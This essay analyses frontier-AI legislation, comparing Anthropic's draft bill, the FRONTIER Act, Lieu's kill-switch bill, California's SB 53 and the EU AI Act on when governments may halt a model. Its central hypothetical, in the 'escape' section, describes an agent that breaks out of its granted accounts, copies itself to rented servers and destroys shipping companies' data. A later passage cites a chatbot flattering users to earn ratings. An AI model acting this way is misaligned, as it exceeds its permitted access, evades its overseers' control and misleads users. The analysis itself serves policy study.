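Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

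Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who decides. A judge would hear the case before the company had to stop. That would protect the company from a mistaken or vindictive official, a danger Anthropic had some reason to take seriously after its year of dealings with the Commerce and Defense Departments. The hearing could be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the government would have to persuade a judge with no technical staff. The draft's list of causes also seems shorter, since the reported version mentions neither chemical nor nuclear weapons.

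Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* was harsher, objecting to the narrow conditions for a halt and describing a conflict of interest in letting laboratories pay the evaluators who judge their models. The draft would forbid tying the payment to the result, but evaluators may still feel some pressure if they want to be hired again. Anthropic told Reuters that the draft followed a framework it had published earlier in the year.

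None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before two House committees in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reported that the act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November. The law firm expected Lieu to press for his bill in the next Congress. No member appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

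The new Democratic majorities improve the bills' chances, but President Trump can veto the bills. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

### An escape that costs $300 million

Suppose a company with $6 billion in annual revenue sells a frontier model in the United States and Europe. A customer uses an agent built on the model for routine software maintenance. The agent breaks out of the accounts it was given, copies itself to rented servers and destroys data at several shipping companies. The developer cannot stop it for three days. The damage comes to $300 million, but nobody is hurt.

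| Law or bill | Must the developer report it? | Can anyone order a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as serious harm to property | Yes, the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a loss of control | Only if a much larger harm still threatens |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear from press accounts | Only a judge, and only if a much larger harm still threatens |

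In California, the escape clearly meets the part of the definition about evading control, but $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage required. It is not reportable as a loss of control either, because nobody was injured. The attorney general's one remaining argument is that the law also requires a report of harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a risk can be larger than the harm that follows. If the agent could easily have destroyed $2 billion of data, perhaps the catastrophic risk materialized even though the actual damage was smaller. The developer would answer that a risk of $1 billion in damage has not materialized until the damage reaches $1 billion, which seems the more natural reading. The result might change if the agent had deceived its developer to get out, since the law treats some deception as an incident in its own right. New York's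 amended law largely follows California's definitions, so the same arguments would apply there.

The FRONTIER Act would result in a report, but whether the Secretary could issue an order would depend on the timing. If the damage stood at $300 million and was doubling every day, it would pass $1 billion within two days, and the Secretary could issue a provisional order at once. If the developer had already deleted every copy, the Secretary would need evidence that the model was likely to do something much worse next time. The escape would be part of that evidence, but the bill does not say how likely the next catastrophe has to be. It therefore leaves open the same dispute over a small chance of great harm as the Benzene case did.

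The agent would qualify under Lieu's bill on two grounds, because it caused more than $100 million of damage and because it pursued a goal nobody had given it. Homeland Security could order the company to suspend similar agents, or the whole model if that was proportionate. If the agent had escaped from a hacking test, the company could use the argument about structured testing.

In Europe the Commission could act without waiting for a billion-dollar loss, provided the danger met the definition of systemic risk. An agent that can copy itself and attack companies across borders probably meets it. Under the Act, providers must report serious harm to property, and the code gives signatories up to 15 days to do so, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But a recall would have little effect on copies already running on someone else's servers, and neither would an American shutdown order,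 which can bind the developer but not the agent.

### Whether to name the danger

An explicit power to stop AI models would settle most of the legal questions that made the earlier statutes hard to use against OpenAI. Section 8 identifies the official, the danger and the activities that the official may stop, including internal use. That would provide the clear authorization that a judge may demand after *West Virginia v. EPA*. OpenAI could still dispute the evidence or argue that the statute violated the Constitution, but it could hardly claim that Congress had not considered stopping AI models.

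Naming the risk in a statute also gives companies notice. A person who faces ten years in prison for disobeying an order is entitled to know what it forbids. The FRONTIER Act requires the order to describe the dangerous conduct, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If a statute only told an official to protect "the public interest" in AI, a developer would have to guess which experiments were permitted.

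However, a specific power can displace general ones. The FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground. The clause does not protect companies from action over smaller dangers, so an agency would have a reason to understate a danger. For example, the Federal Trade Commission could still sue over the $300 million escape as an unfair practice, but if it also sought to restrict the model because the next escape might kill thousands, the company would invoke the clause.

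Even without such a clause, courts can treat narrower statutes or failed bills as evidence against a general power, as the Supreme Court did in cases about tobacco and power plants. If the FRONTIER Act fails again in 2027, a developer will probably cite its failure as proof that existing law gives nobody the power to stop a model.

A list also leaves out harms that its drafters did not imagine. Suppose a frontier model runs the valves at a chemical plant, follows its instructions, makes an error and releases a gas that kills 200 people. The accident would probably fall outside the definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because the model did not help with a weapon, launch a cyberattack or evade control, and an honest error is probably not murder or assault. A hundred separate escapes that cost $20 million each would also fall outside, because the $2 billion of damage would not come from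 a single incident. The FRONTIER Act also excludes losses in the value of shares, so if a model set off a stock-market crash, the losses might not count as damage.

High thresholds keep a politically appointed official from suspending a company's product over an ordinary accident, and they make the bills easier to pass. But the most useful warnings may come from accidents below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by setting one threshold for reporting and a much higher one for stopping a product. Legislators could add a step between them, such as a suspension of a few days after any escape that causes $100 million of damage.

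General words also cause problems, as Lieu's bill shows. A system that pursues any unintended goal could be an agent attacking hospitals or a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training. Homeland Security would have to respond proportionately, which should prevent it from shutting the chatbot down, but the company would still have to report incidents under a definition it could not easily apply. The EU's reference to harm to "society as a whole" has the same problem. The code of practice makes it more manageable, because companies know at least four of the risks they have to consider.

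Another approach defines the danger by what a model can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit the release of systems that meet criteria such as accelerating AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut them down, according to Crowell & Moring. Regulators could then act before anyone had estimated the damage. But capability tests can miss an ability or wrongly detect one, and some of these abilities are commercially valuable, since a company may want a model that can break into its own network to help protect it.

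A statute could combine a general definition with named examples and say that the examples are not exhaustive. That statement matters because judges often limit a catch-all phrase to things like the items listed before it, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case. The EU takes roughly this approach, with the general wording in the article and the examples in a code that the Commission can have revised without amending the Act.

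The other possibility is a list that officials can extend, like the public interests in Britain's Enterprise Act. Congress could not copy the British procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law and sending it to the president. But Congress could let the Commerce Department add new dangers by rule, under a standard such as comparable severity, and make each addition expire unless Congress confirmed it in a statute. The present bills would grant narrower rulemaking powers. Lieu's bill would let officials update which companies and systems it covers, but not what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

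Even a well-drafted definition would leave the decision to an official. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order but does not have to, much as the 2005 nuclear statute let the NRC consider air attacks and then leave them out. A developer could ask a court to review an order. People who wanted an order the Secretary didn't issue would probably have no such remedy, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.
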